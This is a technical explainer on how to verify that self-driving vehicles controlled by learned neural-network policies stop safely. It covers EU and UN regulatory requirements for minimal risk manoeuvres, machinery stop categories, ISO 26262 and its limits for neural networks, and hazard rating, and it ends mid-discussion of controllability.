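# Verifying that self-driving vehicles with learned driving policies stop safely

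## What it means to stop a self-driving vehicle safely

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle that can travel with nobody steering, braking or watching the road. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. No such system works everywhere. Authorities in the European Union approve these systems under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which ties each one to an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed it.

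Like any car, a self-driving vehicle has to stop at lights and in queues, but its automated driving system (ADS) also needs stop functions that an ordinary car leaves to its driver. It may have to stop because a passenger or remote operator commands it, or because it has lost a camera or run into fog it cannot handle, with nobody at the wheel to take over. Once stopped, the vehicle has to stay still until it can move safely. Engineers have long verified such functions by using analysis and testing to show that they meet their specifications, but they developed this practice on machines with hand-written control logic. In a growing number of vehicles, a neural network makes the driving decisions. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, whose values come from training on data rather than from a programmer. How much of the older practice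 applies to these vehicles depends on which part of stopping is being verified.

### Rules, modules and end-to-end policies

Fixed rules are the easiest driving logic to verify. One such rule is to brake when an obstacle is closer than the braking distance plus a margin. An engineer can read this rule, compare it with the requirement and test it on either side of the threshold. But driving requires many such rules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes engineers spending years on heuristics for rare situations, because the range of possible traffic scenes has no practical limit.

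Most developers therefore split the task into modules. Perception software finds and classifies objects in the sensor data, prediction software forecasts where those objects will be over the next few seconds, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some modules may be neural networks while others remain hand-written. The modules exchange quantities that a person can inspect, such as a box drawn around a cyclist or a forecast of the cyclist's path. If the car fails to brake, engineers can check the log to see whether perception missed the cyclist or the planner chose a bad path. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this ability to pinpoint the faulty module as the main advantage of the design. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes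 two drawbacks: developers may tune a perception module to detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and each interface can discard information that the planner needed.

A learned policy is a function, trained on data, that makes driving decisions. It is end-to-end if it maps sensor data directly to a trajectory or to control commands. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software became end-to-end with version 12 in 2024, when, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single neural network replaced the whole chain from camera to actuator, along with thousands of lines of hand-written code. Training commonly has two phases. In imitation learning, the network learns to predict what competent human drivers did in recorded situations. In reinforcement learning, it then drives largely in simulation, and training adjusts its parameters towards behaviour that receives a higher numerical reward,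 for instance for keeping larger safety margins.

The label "end-to-end" covers a wide range of designs. Guan and colleagues point out that many current end-to-end systems still produce intermediate representations, such as a map of occupied space, and count as end-to-end because training optimizes every part for the final plan. Engineers can inspect these representations, but a correct map does not establish that the chosen trajectory depends on it in the way a viewer would assume.

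The most basic problem in verifying a learned driving policy is the loss of a specification to test against. Recorded driving shows what people did, but not how far from a half-hidden pedestrian a car should begin to brake. A reward function is closer to a specification, but it scores outcomes and doesn't determine what the car will do in a given scene. Testers therefore need a pass criterion from outside the training data and reward function.

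A learned driving policy also lacks readable logic. A reviewer can print every parameter of the network without learning when it will brake. The network has no branch labelled "stop for a school bus", so a tester can't list its branches and exercise each one, as they could with hand-written code.

Retraining also makes a learned policy harder to verify. An engineer who edits one written rule can trace which other functions use it and repeat the tests for those, but retraining can shift parameters throughout the network, so an update meant to improve merging may also alter braking at crossings. Developers retrain routinely. In the cycle that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, the manufacturer selects difficult cases from its fleet, retrains the model on them, distils the result (trains a further network to reproduce it) and sends that network to the vehicles. Test results for an earlier version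 are evidence about a different function, so relying on them requires an argument that they still apply.

Guan and colleagues explain that when a policy trained by imitation drifts away from what the human drivers did, it enters situations that are rare in its training data, and its errors can compound. Many of the situations that call for an unplanned stop are also rare in that data, because people seldom record good driving with a failed camera or a failing power supply.

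Developers can add a run-time monitor, a separate component that checks the policy's output while the vehicle is driving and can override it. If the monitor's logic is simple and written down, developers can do part of the verification with familiar methods.

### Faults, failures and integrity levels

Safety engineers distinguish a fault from a failure. In the European Commission's definitions, a fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect. For example, a contact welded shut inside a stop button is a fault. It may have no effect for years, but if someone presses the button and the machine keeps running, that is a failure. Engineers use fault injection to test how a system handles faults. They introduce faults deliberately and check whether the system detects them in time and responds safely.

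Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from faults and malfunctions, and ISO 26262 is the standard for it in road vehicles. A vehicle can also be dangerous when nothing is broken, for example if the camera is intact and the software runs as built, but the network does not recognise a pedestrian carrying a mattress. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of risk under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). In both cases, the European criterion is that a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD.

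Learned policies shift much of the concern from functional safety towards SOTIF. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies the ISO 26262 process to hardware failures and software bugs, but treats shortfalls in what the algorithms can do as inevitable and has developers measure them statistically. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) argues that conventional functional safety standards have failed to address the particular characteristics of machine-learned software.

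An integrity level specifies how much rigour a safety function requires. Road vehicles have Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) A to D, machinery has performance levels (PL) a to e, and the general standard IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, each running from least to most strict. As *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) summarises ISO 26262, a hazard analysis produces safety goals with their ASILs, which determine how thorough analysis, design and verification must be. These levels don't measure driving skill, and a brake controller built to ASIL D will carry out a mistaken command as dependably as a correct one.

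### Stopping a machine

The established rules for stop functions come from industrial machinery. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, a single human action must be enough to trigger an emergency stop. The function must be available at all times and override all other functions and operations. It stays in effect until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not itself restart the machine. On a vehicle, the term emergency stop also covers a stop commanded by a safety device, if that stop overrides all other motion commands.

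Under the ISO standard, a person should be able to press the emergency stop button without having to think about the consequences, and the stop must not create additional hazards. It is hard to guarantee both for a car on a motorway with a lorry close behind. However, the standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories for machines, which differ in what happens to the machine's power. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) matches these categories to functions built into motor drives in its report on safe drive controls.

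| Stop category | What happens | Matching drive function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once; the machine runs down uncontrolled | Safe torque off (STO) |
| 1 | The machine makes a controlled stop under power, then power goes off | Safe stop 1 |
| 2 | The machine makes a controlled stop and power stays on | Safe stop 2 |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the drive power off. Safe torque off removes the power that a motor needs to produce torque, but it does not brake the motor, which "coasts down unbraked", in DGUV's words, if it is turning. If gravity or another outside force acts on the load, the designer may have to add a mechanical brake, and an emergency stop on a vertical axis requires one.

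A controlled stop relies on the drive, which may itself be faulty. In the simplest version of safe stop 1, the drive starts to decelerate and a timer removes the torque after a set delay. Nothing checks the deceleration in between, so a defective drive could keep running, or at worst speed up, until the timer expires. A version that monitors the deceleration catches the defect sooner, but it responds by removing the torque, after which the drive can no longer perform a controlled stop. DGUV states that its examples assume a machine that is safe once its drive has no power.

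### The same stop at 50 km/h

For a moving car that assumption fails, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. If a vehicle travels at speed *v*, the system takes a time *t* to respond and the vehicle then slows at a constant rate *a*, the stopping distance is

*d* = *v t* + *v*² / (2*a*).

At a speed *v* of 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), a car with a half-second delay travels about 7 metres before it starts to brake.

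| Response | Deceleration | Distance to standstill | Time to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 8 m/s² | about 19 m | about 2 s |
| Moderate braking | 4 m/s² | about 31 m | about 4 s |
| Torque removed, no braking | about 0.2 m/s² | nearly 500 m | about 70 s |

The figure of 0.2 m/s² is a rough estimate of the deceleration from rolling resistance and air drag on a level road. A two per cent downhill gradient cancels it, so the car does not stop. Safe torque off is a complete stop function for many machines because friction quickly brings their moving parts to rest, or a guard covers those parts until they stop. A car at speed needs working brakes, and it also needs working steering to stay in its lane or leave it.

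The table also shows that every extra half-second of delay adds 7 metres to the stopping distance, however good the brakes are. This delay includes the time the system takes to detect that something is wrong. The shortest stop is not always the safest, because the harder a car brakes, the less room the driver behind has to react.

### The minimal risk manoeuvre and where it ends

When an automated driving system (ADS) cannot continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) to bring the vehicle to a stop. The intended end state is the minimal risk condition (MRC), which the European Commission defines as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. United Nations texts of 2026 call this a "mitigated risk condition". During an MRM the vehicle is still driving and may steer, signal, change lanes and look for a place to stop, whereas an emergency stop overrides whatever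 the vehicle was doing.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly thirty reasons for starting such a manoeuvre. Some are breakdowns or sudden changes within the ODD, such as a sensor fault, a lost radio link or flash ice. Others arise at the edge of the ODD, and the rest are events that the designers did not consider. Several of these problems also make the manoeuvre harder to carry out. A car that has to stop because its internal power supply is failing, for example, may have little power left for steering and sensors.

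How a self-driving vehicle can stop safely depends on what it can still do. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes three responses to failure. A fail-safe response brings the vehicle straight to a standstill. A fail-degraded response keeps it driving under restrictions, for example to pull over onto the shoulder. A fail-operational response uses duplicate equipment to maintain full performance. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues that an automated driving system needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to match different degrees of degradation. A car with most of its sensors working might reach a lay-by, but if it has lost its forward view, stopping in its lane may be its best option.

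The concept of a minimal risk condition (MRC) rests on the assumption, stated explicitly in *When Stopping Fails* (2026), that less motion means less risk. This is usually true, but not for a car stopped on a level crossing or just beyond a blind bend. Kröger and Brettin therefore treat the MRC as the least risky state available at the moment, which need not be safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that simply braking without analysing the surroundings is not a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end in an MRC, because any other manoeuvre may do so too.

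### Four claims

To assert that a vehicle stops safely is to assert four things:

1. A stop command stops the vehicle.
2. The system detects when it must stop.
3. The manoeuvre and the stopping place are safe.
4. The vehicle stays stopped until there is good reason to release it.

A safety case has to support each of them separately, because good evidence for one may not support another. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

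Obeying a stop command is the requirement closest to traditional machinery safety. Designers can route the command from the button through the controller to the brakes, bypassing the learned policy. The existing methods for faults and integrity levels then apply largely unchanged, but only if the bypass is complete. If the stop request is instead an input to the neural network, showing that the vehicle obeys it means verifying learned behaviour.

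Detection errors can cause missed stops, where the vehicle fails to stop when it should, or needless stops, where it stops when it does not need to. Making the system more sensitive tends to reduce missed stops but increase needless ones, so a low rate of missed stops means little without the rate of needless stops. Some triggers are also much easier to detect than others. A dead sensor may give no signal, whereas a network can produce a confident-looking trajectory even for a scene unlike anything in its training. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of fallback methods, found that researchers typically manage physical hazards with formal guarantees but rely heavily on empirical testing for unfamiliar inputs and for anomalies in the meaning of a scene. Fail-safe switching also assumes that the system has already identified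 the fault, so a proof that the response is safe applies only when the fault is detected.

Whether the manoeuvre and the stopping place are safe depends on other people. A braking test on an empty track measures the car's stopping distance and deceleration, but it cannot show whether a following driver would have time to react or whether an ambulance could get past the stopped car.

Release looks like the simplest of the four and is easy to overlook. DGUV explains that on a factory floor, a person must reset an emergency stop where the command was given, so that they can see that the danger zone is clear. A remote operator can't see the area directly and depends on the cameras and radio link of a vehicle that has just had a problem. The cause of the stop may also be only partly resolved. For example, the car might be able to drive on one of its two power supplies. Kröger and Brettin found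 that the rules require confirmation that the cause is gone, but leave the procedure for moving off largely unspecified and give no guidance for a car whose fault persists. The operator then has to weigh the danger of driving a damaged car against that of leaving it where it stands.

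## What regulations and standards require of a stop

A learned policy has no specification of its own, so the pass criteria for a stop have to come from elsewhere, starting with the law. In the European Union, the main text is the regulation on fully automated vehicles that the European Commission issued in 2022. It covers passenger and goods vehicles that drive within a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves (valet parking). Such a vehicle may have a driver's seat, but control can pass between a person and the automated driving system (ADS) only at standstill. If the ADS cannot continue while the vehicle is moving, it therefore has to stop the vehicle itself.

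### When EU law requires a stop

The performance requirements in Annex II of the regulation oblige the ADS to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) after certain failures, at the edge of the operational design domain (ODD) and after a collision.

A failure triggers the manoeuvre only if it prevents the ADS from performing the driving task. If a fault does not significantly compromise performance, the ADS has to respond safely but may keep driving. It must therefore diagnose its own faults and evaluate whether it can still drive. Diagnosis is familiar engineering, but the evaluation is harder to test when a neural network does the driving, because losing one camera may matter little in one scene and a lot in another.

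Annex II lists ODD conditions that the ADS must recognise, including rain, snow, fog, time of day, light, lane markings, the type of road and, where applicable, the geographical area. The ADS must also anticipate leaving its ODD, which gives it a chance to stop before conditions become too difficult. The manufacturer sets the ODD's limits, so a test of this trigger checks the vehicle against its own manufacturer's limits. If a limit is "heavy rain" rather than a measured rate of rainfall, a tester can hardly show that the vehicle exceeded it.

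The wording for collisions is weaker. The ADS must "aim" to stop the vehicle and perform an MRM, presumably because a crash can destroy the equipment the manoeuvre needs.

The automated driving system must give occupants a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre. An operator on board or at a remote station may also request one if the manufacturer's safety concept includes such an operator. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock once it is safe, and passengers must have a way out of the stationary vehicle.

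When a passenger requests a stop under this rule, the ADS keeps driving and chooses where to stop, so the request is not an emergency stop in the sense used for machinery. Annex II does not require a separate circuit from a button to the brakes, so evidence of compliance with the rule does not show that a stop command bypasses the learned policy.

### How hard, and where

During an MRM, the vehicle must slow to a standstill with the aim of keeping the deceleration demand at or below 4.0 m/s². From 100 km/h, braking at that rate takes about 7 seconds and 96 metres, excluding the response delay. The limit applies to the deceleration the ADS commands, and the actual deceleration will be lower on ice.

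The regulation permits harder braking after a severe failure of the ADS or the vehicle, but it does not define "severe". A tester who records a demand of 6 m/s² can't call it a pass or a fail without classifying the failure. The limit applies only to the MRM. Emergency braking to avoid a collision comes under other provisions, which set no such limit.

Vehicles that carry standing or unbelted passengers must normally stay below a combined horizontal acceleration of 2.4 m/s², but the regulation allows them to exceed this in emergencies. A shuttle bus travelling at 50 km/h needs about 40 metres to stop when braking at 2.4 m/s², and 24 metres at 4.0 m/s². The manufacturer has to decide when a shorter stop justifies the greater risk of a passenger falling.

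The vehicle must stop "in the safest possible place", taking account of the surrounding traffic and road infrastructure. The regulation does not rank hard shoulders, lay-bys and traffic lanes, or specify how far a vehicle should drive to reach a better place. To judge whether a place was the safest possible, a tester must know which other places the vehicle could have reached, which depends on what still worked. If a failure affects the brakes or steering, the manoeuvre has to allow for the remaining performance, so a stop in a traffic lane could be acceptable for a car with damaged steering but not for an intact one.

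The regulation is more precise about records. The ADS must log the start of each MRM and the moment the vehicle reaches the minimal risk condition (MRC), with the reason, position, time and software version. If the log shows a start but no MRC, the manoeuvre may have failed. But the time stamps need only be accurate to one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. Testers need more accurate instruments than the mandatory log to check a response delay of half a second.

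### The 2026 amendment

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amends the regulation by revising several definitions and part of the assessment rules and adding an annex on valet parking. The amendment entered into force on 24 March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), and the consolidated version of the regulation bears the same date. The amendment leaves Annex II unchanged, so the triggers, the 4.0 m/s² aim, the "safest possible place" and the conditions for leaving the MRC still apply as written in 2022.

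The amendment was meant to allow mass production of vehicles with automated valet parking. Since 2022, manufacturers had been able to sell fully automated vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. The Commission lifted that limit first for valet parking, where the speed may not exceed 30 km/h.

The new annex has more concrete rules for stopping. The vehicle must go directly to the MRC if it recognises that it is damaged or being misused. It may carry on if it appears to have left its ODD, for example because of a temporary error in its position estimate, but then confirms that it is still inside. This last rule is one of the few provisions aimed at preventing needless stops.

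The annex also prescribes fault injection. While the vehicle drives itself, testers cover a sensor that monitors its path, cut a sensor's data connection, interrupt the wireless link to the car park and disable a relevant vehicle system. In each test, the vehicle has to detect the problem and react safely. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, so the annex specifies the faults but not, for instance, how far the vehicle may travel afterwards. These tests suit a learned policy well because nobody has to read its logic. But they take place at parking speed, where stopping almost anywhere is tolerable.

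### UN Regulation No. 185 and its global counterpart

The United Nations texts of 2026 cover a wider range of vehicles and rely less on prescribed tests. At its session of 22–26 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), voted on two parallel documents, UN Regulation No. 185 and a global technical regulation that the online register GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 26.

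These texts differ in legal standing. The global technical regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, a favourable vote formally establishes such a regulation. Each member should then begin adopting all or part of it into national law, or explain in writing why it cannot. The regulation imposes no duty on manufacturers in a country until that country adopts it into law.

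UN Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. It falls under a 1958 agreement by which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July 2026 opened a six-month objection period that runs to the end of January 2027. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the member parties object in that time. It would then enter into force at once, except for parties that have objected or have given notice that they do not intend to apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported after the vote that entry into force was about a month away, which does not match the formal notice.

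Both documents use "mitigated risk condition" for what the EU regulation calls a "minimal risk condition". In their final revisions, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the drafters also replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The change is sensible because "minimal" means the lowest risk available, which a manufacturer would find hard to prove, while "mitigated" only means reduced. The drafters kept a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² in the same table of the global text.

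Unlike the EU regulation, the UN texts also cover systems that can ask a person, called the fallback user, to take over. The drafters call features that rely on a fallback user ADSF-1 and those that do not ADSF-2. When there is a fallback user, a missed stop may involve that person's failure to respond in time as well as a system fault, so the evidence has to cover both.

SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards organisation, objected to draft guidance that would have let features without a fallback user meet a lower standard for the MRC. In SAE's reading, features with and without a fallback user must both aim, after leaving the ODD, to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. The drafting group did not settle how the two kinds of feature should differ. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records a recommendation to remove the guidance on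 this point and leave the question to the next phase of work.

The UN requirements specify when an ADS must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is. A proposal in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have the vehicle fully stopped with the parking brake on, and possibly the hazard lights. It lists stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space as possible endings. The parking brake is easy to check, but the list of endings is too broad to fail any vehicle on, since it ranges from the least protected place to the most protected.

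Stop commands can also come from outside the vehicle. Under a British proposal for the guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the ADS should have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from police and other road safety agents, such as an order to pull over or to stop after a collision. The instruction may be a siren, a spoken message or a written sign. Because no circuit carries these instructions to the brakes, the vehicle must first perceive and understand them. Testing this kind of stop therefore tests perception, although the proposal allows manufacturers to use a remote operator instead.

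### A safety case in place of a fixed test

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report that appears with UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This approach is understandable because the systems' designs differ so much and change with each retraining. It also means that manufacturers have to propose much of what a fixed test would have specified, and assessors have to judge those proposals.

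The general benchmark in the draft global regulation is a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, told the US government that this comparison is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. The objection is especially strong for stops, because a human driver's response to fog offers some basis for comparison, but a failed lidar unit (a laser distance sensor) has no close human equivalent.

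The draft also leaves the amount of testing open. It requires "sufficient" tests of the fallback response, which a European Commission proposal interprets as referring to the scope of those tests. The proposal encourages manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios, but it removed earlier references to statistical methods for deciding the sample size. Without a sample size tied to a target failure rate, a manufacturer could pass every fallback test and still have weak evidence about rare failures. The guidance would not be binding, and according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the World Forum will not consider adopting it until March 2027.

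Because there are few fixed tests before approval, more of the evidence must come from reports from vehicles in service. The draft calls for prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on wider trends. Failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary is a reportable occurrence.

SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to revise the guidance on this reporting duty, points out that the text does not require a report when a vehicle reaches its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, and does not define an unsafe stopping place. Nor does the text require a report when conflicts with other road users occur while the vehicle is in that condition. A car that stops just beyond a blind bend has therefore achieved its mitigated risk condition for reporting purposes. Other reporting duties may apply if another car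 hits it, but the authority may never learn of it if traffic only swerves around the car for ten minutes.

This gap weakens the scheme where it most needs data, which is on whether stopping places were safe. That is the hardest part of a stop to test on a track, and operating experience would be the natural way to learn about it. Consumer Reports asked that US incident reports state whether the ADS had initiated a minimal risk condition, left its ODD, suffered a relevant failure or used remote assistance, and that manufacturers also supply the distance driven. Those data would help regulators calculate how often stops feature in incidents, but not how many uneventful stops ended in a bad place.

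### Which standard answers which question

Regulations leave most of the engineering detail to technical standards. No single standard covers a safe stop, and the standards for road vehicles and for machinery developed separately.

| Standard | Question about the stop | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Does it still work when hardware or software develops a fault? | Public roads |
| ISO 21448 | Is a system with no faults good enough at deciding when and how to stop? | Public roads |
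| ISO 23793 | What must the minimal risk manoeuvre achieve? | Public roads |
| ISO 13850 | What must happen when someone presses the emergency stop? | Mines, ports, warehouses, factories |
| ISO 13849 | How dependable is the control system that carries out the stop? | Mines, ports, warehouses, factories |
| IEC 61800-5-2 | What must a motor drive do on a safety command such as safe torque off? | Drives in machinery |

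Kröger and Brettin describe ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as the standards that manufacturers must meet to show that an automated vehicle reflects the current state of technology. The standards correspond to the EU regulation's requirements that manufacturers address "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, and "operational safety", which concerns problems such as missed detections, fog and foreseeable misuse. Both standards cover the vehicle's behaviour up to standstill but cover much less of what happens afterwards.

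ISO 23793 is the only one of the six devoted to the MRM. Part 1, published in 2024, distinguishes stops in the lane from stops on the road shoulder. Part 2, which Kröger and Brettin cite as a draft, covers minimum requirements and test procedures for a shoulder stop from start to finish. That would give testers a common procedure for one of the better ways to stop. Part 2 does not cover in-lane stops, which a badly damaged vehicle may have to attempt.

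The machinery standards apply to vehicles that work as machines on closed sites, such as a haul truck in a mine, a container carrier in a port or a driverless forklift in a warehouse. The site operator can restrict entry, limit speeds and train workers, so an abrupt stop is usually the right response, and a red button that removes drive power makes sense. The manufacturer has none of these controls on a public road. A developer may still use machinery methods for a stop button or motor drive in a road vehicle, but meeting the machinery standards does not satisfy the road rules. A vehicle that works in a port and also drives on public roads has to meet both sets of requirements.

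ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600, on safety cases for autonomous products, cover the overall argument for safety rather than the stop itself.

### ISO 26262 and neural networks

ISO 26262 was not designed for machine learning. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how much of the standard's first edition could apply to neural networks. The standard's part on software lists 75 development techniques, 34 for individual software units and the rest for the architecture that connects them. How strongly it recommends each technique depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). For example, it highly recommends graceful degradation, which keeps a reduced function running after an error, at ASIL C and D, but highly recommends independent parallel redundancy only at ASIL D.

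Salay and colleagues sorted the unit techniques by whether they work for a trained model. Many techniques that treat the software as a closed box, such as testing input values on either side of a boundary, apply directly. Fault injection does too, since a tester can break connections in a network or change its weights at random. A walk-through, in which reviewers follow the code step by step, would need adapting because people cannot follow a network's parameters that way. Other techniques, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, do not apply to networks.

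The tests that carry over to learned policies need a requirement with a definite boundary, which only some stop requirements have. Testers can check behavior on either side of a deceleration limit of 4.0 m/s², whether a network or a written rule controls the brakes. They can't do this for "the safest possible place" because the phrase doesn't define a boundary.

The standard assumes that developers fully specify a component's behaviour and can verify each step of refinement against that specification. Learned components don't meet this assumption, because a training set is always an incomplete specification. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard could require conventional programming for any function that can be fully specified, and accept machine learning with partial specifications for tasks such as recognising pedestrians. Much of an emergency stop can be fully specified, such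 as applying the brakes when the button closes the circuit, but choosing a stopping place cannot, because it depends on perceiving the scene.

They also recommended that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end learning. The standard relies on a stable hierarchy of components that people can examine separately. Any such structure inside an end-to-end network emerges from training, and retraining on slightly different data can rearrange it. For the same reason, when they sorted techniques, they assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside individual units and connect those units with ordinary code. Their sorting therefore does not show that those techniques would be adequate for a single network that drives the whole car.

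The analysis predates the second edition of ISO 26262, published in 2018, which added parts on semiconductors and motorcycles but no catalogue of methods for trained networks. The larger changes came in separate documents. Salay and colleagues had wanted the definition of a hazard to include harm that arises without a malfunction, particularly when people misjudge what the automation can do. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such harm, including foreseeable misuse, so developers now use it alongside ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 later added guidance specific to artificial intelligence. None of these documents supplies the missing specification for a learned stop.

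### Who may release a stopped vehicle

The rules differ most clearly on restarting. Under Annex II of the EU regulation, a vehicle may leave the MRC only after "self-checks of the ADS or/and" an operator confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is no longer present. The "or/and" means that a self-check alone is enough, and the same wording applies to resuming normal operation after a collision. According to Kröger and Brettin, ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction with the system to resume operation after an MRC.

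| Source of the rule | What has to happen before the vehicle moves |
|---|---|
| EU regulation, Annex II | The ADS checks itself, an operator confirms, or both |
| EU valet parking annex | A driver may switch to manual mode and drive the vehicle away |
| ISO 23793-1 | A person must always interact with the system |
| German and Swiss rules | An operator checks the manoeuvres that the ADS proposes and accepts or selects one |

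Under Swiss law, if the automated driving system cannot move off, only a driver who is physically present may move the vehicle. German law allows the stationary vehicle to request a different manoeuvre from the operator, but the vehicle must accept the suggestion before it can be carried out.

A manufacturer can comply with both the EU regulation and ISO 23793-1 by always involving a person in restarting a stopped vehicle. The two conflict when a manufacturer wants its vehicles to restart by themselves, as a robotaxi company might after a short patch of fog. Such a design could gain EU approval without conforming to the ISO standard, which is not law.

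A car stopped in a motorway lane is in danger for as long as it stays there, and a self-check may take seconds where an operator responsible for several vehicles needs minutes. But the self-check may depend on the same sensors and software that have just had trouble. If a network failed to detect an obstacle before the stop, it may miss it again and report that the road is clear. Human confirmation only partly reduces this weakness, because a remote operator sees the scene mainly through the same sensors.

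If the vehicle decides for itself when to end a stop, developers need evidence of how often the self-check clears a vehicle that still has the problem. If a person decides, developers need evidence that the operator's screens and radio link provide enough information for the decision, and that people decide correctly under time pressure. A working "resume" button would satisfy the literal wording about human interaction without showing that the operator has enough information or decides correctly.

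The EU regulation makes limited provision for a fault that persists. Its definition of an operator's tasks lets an operator, after an MRM, ask the ADS to use its remaining performance to move the stationary vehicle to a nearby preferable location at no more than 6 km/h. This seems to conflict with the rule that the vehicle may leave the MRC only when the cause has gone, and Annex II does not reconcile the two. At 6 km/h, a vehicle takes a minute to cover 100 metres. That distance may be enough to clear a junction or reach a nearby shoulder, but on a motorway a vehicle with a known fault would spend that minute moving slowly through fast traffic.

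## Hazard analysis of stopping and failing to stop

Under the rules, manufacturers propose many of the pass criteria for a stop, so they first have to work out which failures to stop matter and how much. Engineers do this with hazard analysis, a family of structured methods for listing what could go wrong, tracing the causes and ranking the results. Several of these methods assume that every part of a system has a written specification, which a learned policy lacks.

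One example is enough to compare the hazards of stopping with those of failing to stop. A driverless car controlled by an end-to-end policy is travelling at 50 km/h on an urban road with one lane in each direction. Parked cars line the kerb and another car is following. Moisture behind the front camera's cover is slowly blurring the picture. The car should detect the blurring, slow down, stop in a sensible place and stay there until someone has dealt with the camera.

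### Rating the hazard

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) comes early in development under ISO 26262. Analysts list the vehicle's functions and the ways each could malfunction, combine every resulting hazard with a driving situation, and rate each combination on three scales. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes these scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure is how often the vehicle is in that situation, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). Controllability is an average driver's ability to avoid the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

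Analysts convert the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) using a lookup table, which *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) adapts from the standard. The table gives the same result as adding the class numbers, where a total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Lower totals, or a zero on any scale, require only ordinary quality management (QM). Every combination with an ASIL also gets a safety goal, from which engineers derive the detailed requirements.

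If the car drives on with its blurred camera and a pedestrian steps out, plausible ratings are S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and, with nobody on board to brake, C3 for controllability. Together these give ASIL D. The exposure rating depends on how often the car meets crossing pedestrians, not on how often cameras mist up.

HARA rates what the vehicle does, so analysts can apply it to a learned policy as well as to written rules without knowing how the car makes decisions. But ISO 26262 covers only hazards that arise from malfunctions, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out. That includes the leaking camera seal but not a working camera facing a low sun, which falls under ISO 21448. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), hazard evaluation under ISO 21448 draws on the same three scales, so analysts can rate both causes in one table.

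### Controllability when nobody is driving

The controllability scale is designed for vehicles with a driver, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* calls its use for uncrewed vehicles "potentially problematic". Analysts have used different substitutes for the driver when applying the scale.

The most cautious approach is to give every hazard the worst controllability rating, C3. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* expects ratings to generally rise to C3 once a car no longer relies on constant human supervision. But if everything is rated C3, the scale no longer distinguishes a gentle stop from a violent one, even though the driver behind has a much better chance of avoiding a collision when the stop is gentle.

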